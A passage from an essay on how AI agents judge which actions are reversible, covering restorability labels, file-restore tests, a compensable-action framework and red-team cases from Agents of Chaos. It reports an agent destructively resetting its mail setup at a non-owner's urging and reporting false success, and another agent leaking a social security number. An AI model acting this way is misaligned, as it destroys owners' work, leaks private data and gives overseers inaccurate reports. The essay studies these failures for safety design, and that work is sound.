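The rules treat incidental notifications differently. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar program emails the twenty people invited, the label depends only on whether the agent can move the meeting back, not on what those people now know. That may be sensible for a team meeting, but if the meeting is titled "Redundancies", the notification could be the only part that matters. Waghmare and Sufi accept that the boundary between a disclosure and an incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

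An overwritten file seems much easier to recover, since the agent can save a copy and put it back. One test of this used four small text files and three recovery methods. If nobody else had touched the file, all three methods restored it exactly. If a colleague had meanwhile edited another paragraph, the first method, restoring the saved copy, erased the colleague's work every time. The second, more cautious method detected the later edit and left the file unchanged. The third merged the versions, removing the agent's change and keeping the colleague's. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the second and third methods left the decision to someone else.

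As with the deleted database table, restoring the old state can destroy someone else's work, so the researchers recommend also checking that later legitimate changes survive. The word "restore" does not imply this check, which seems obvious presumably because people care about files mainly for the work in them.

A single label per tool can also hide differences in the circumstances of its use. Closing a browser tab, for example, may lose nothing or may destroy an hour's writing, depending on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that contained unsaved writing and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in the Chromium and Firefox setups they tested but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. If the page had been saving every keystroke, a fresh visit brought everything back.

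### Who decides what counts as recovered?

In this scheme, several people decide what matters. The people who wrote the rules chose the boundary between a disclosure and a notification, and whoever drafts a tool's label decides which of its effects to consider. A company that uses the tool can change the label if it records a reason, and for R2 somebody has to accept any remaining difference.

Sufi's review of the draft labels shows that these judgements matter most when someone has to say that a thing is fully restored. He agreed with 28 of the 34 labels of R0 (nothing changes) in his sample and 30 of the 34 labels of R4 (nobody can take the action back). Of the 31 tools labelled R1 (fully restorable), he left only one there. He moved 15 to R2 (a difference would remain but might be acceptable) and the other 15 to R3 or R4. Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved an AI's suggestions in batches,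 so this isn't an independent check. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if people easily recognize actions that change nothing and actions that nobody can take back.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions in a similar way, using four classes: idempotent (the action only reads), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, but under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an email that delivers content to an outsider is irreversible.

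Each classification suits some emails. A correction repairs nearly all the damage if an agent has told six friends the wrong time for dinner, but almost none if it has sent a medical diagnosis to the patient's employer. The agent may use the same tool to send both emails, and they may be the same size in bytes.

Zhai and colleagues focus mainly on users who change their minds while an agent is working. They call an action compensable if some further step leaves the world in a state "acceptable under the new specification", meaning the user's current instructions. Whether a state counts as recovered therefore depends on what the user wants at that moment.

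When the user gives new instructions, their program goes through the agent's compensable and irreversible actions in order, and a language model judges whether each one still fits. At the first conflict, the program stops, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it as far as it can, and makes a new plan. Suppose an agent arranging a party booked a train at step 3, emailed the guests at step 7 and ordered flowers at step 10, and the user then changes the venue. The train still fits but the email does not, so the program keeps the first six steps, sends the guests a correction and cancels the flowers, even if the flowers would have suited the new venue.

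In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, this produced results about as good as starting over and wasted less than a tenth as many completed steps. The new instructions in these tests directly contradicted something the agent had done, so conflicts were easier to recognize than they would often be in practice. Zhai and colleagues proved that no planning method can avoid the cost of a conflicting action once the agent has taken it. Their proof takes as given the class of each action and a verdict on whether it conflicts. The researchers supplied the classes, and a language model supplied the verdicts.

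### Leaving it to the model's judgement

AI developers now rely on that kind of judgement far more widely. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to take special care over potentially destructive actions. It says that pausing for a person's confirmation is usually most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Where waiting would waste time, the model should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 editions, asks for similar restraint about side effects, especially irreversible ones.

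Both companies leave their models to judge in each case whether an action is destructive or a side effect significant, rather than giving them a complete list of what must be the same afterwards. One short instruction can therefore cover files, bookings and bath water, but the outcome depends on how well the model judges.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which an agent judged badly. They gave several AI agents email accounts, storage and wide powers over their own virtual computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make things go wrong. One agent, Ash, ran on the language model Kimi K2.5.

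A researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting individual emails. When she kept pressing, it looked for other ways and eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked a second time. Ash wiped its local mail setup and reported success.

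The secret email was untouched. Ash had removed only the software and settings on its own machine, and its owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website. He also had to reinstall the mail setup, which had taken a long time to get working.

Ash had asked for confirmation twice, so a rule that agents must ask before destructive actions would not have prevented this unless it also specified whom to ask. The person who approved wanted the secret gone and had nothing to lose if the mail stopped working. The word "nuclear" suggests that the model had some grasp of how drastic the step was. But it didn't consult its owner, or suggest that the researcher change her password, an alternative that Shapira and colleagues point out.

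Another of their agents made a mistake that nobody can undo. The researchers had put invented personal details, including a social security number and a bank account number, into its owner's email. When someone other than the owner asked for the social security number, the agent refused. When he asked for the full email instead, the agent sent it, including the number. Both requests would have revealed the number, but the agent appears to have responded to their wording and not to what the recipient would learn.

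These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and developers have since released much stronger models. Sufi's ratings don't provide an error rate either, because AI helped produce both sets of labels and nobody had an answer key.

To see what an error rate would mean, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which would destroy something its owner wants to keep. If its judgement catches 95% of those 10 and wrongly stops 2% of the rest, the owner gets about 20 needless interruptions a day and, on average, one permanent loss every two days, or 50 in 100 days. A better model could reduce both figures, but the owner would also want to know what was lost. Losing fifty old drafts might not bother anyone, but one of the losses could be the only copy of the family's photographs.

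### What changes when a model can say what people care about

The robot in Armstrong's thought experiment could not know that anyone might treasure bath water. A current language model that is told what is in the widow's bucket will readily advise against kicking it. Designers can therefore ask the model to leave things as their owners would want to find them, instead of having to either list every such attachment or leave them all out.

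The model may learn from general knowledge of this kind that widows keep strange and precious things, but not that this bucket is one of them. To learn that, it needs a clue at the poolside, an answer from the owner or a rule that somebody wrote earlier. General knowledge makes each of these more useful. It helps the model recognize that a bucket with a lid and a ribbon deserves a question, and ask about the water itself instead of the water level.

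The level of description is then somewhere inside the model, where designers can't easily inspect it, and it may not behave like a partition. In a partition, whether two states share a cell doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. But the agent that refused to give out the number and then forwarded the email treated the same outcome in two different ways.

A partition also prevents gradual drift, because if state *a* shares a cell with *b*, and *b* with *c*, then *a* shares a cell with *c*. A model's judgements may not be transitive in this way. Suppose a model classifies a change of 0.1 g of salt per litre as too small to matter. An agent could then lower the salt in the factory's bucket from 5 g per litre to 4.9 g, then to 4.8 g, and so on, and after ten approved steps it would have ruined the water. Comparing every new state with the original would prevent this, if the agent has kept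 a record of the original.

Even a model that understands very well what people value has to apply that understanding while it works. Asking it whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's mail setup tests what it knows, but not what it will do after an hour of failed attempts, with an insistent person demanding a result. To trust a criterion that relies on the model's judgement, designers need evidence of how the model acts in situations like that, as well as how it answers questions. Turner's worry about shared failure applies here too, because the same model would judge both its task and its precautions.

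Ordinary software can check whether a backup exists, whether the agent has permission to restore it and whether the owner has approved, without anyone having to judge what the thing is worth. When Waghmare and Sufi made the backup of a file unavailable in their tests, the edit did not go ahead in any of the 12 runs. A similar check could have stopped Ash until there was a copy of the mail setup and the owner had agreed to the reset. Somebody would still have had to judge whether a reinstalled mail setup was as good as the old one, and whether Ash's owner was entitled to decide what happened to another person's secret.
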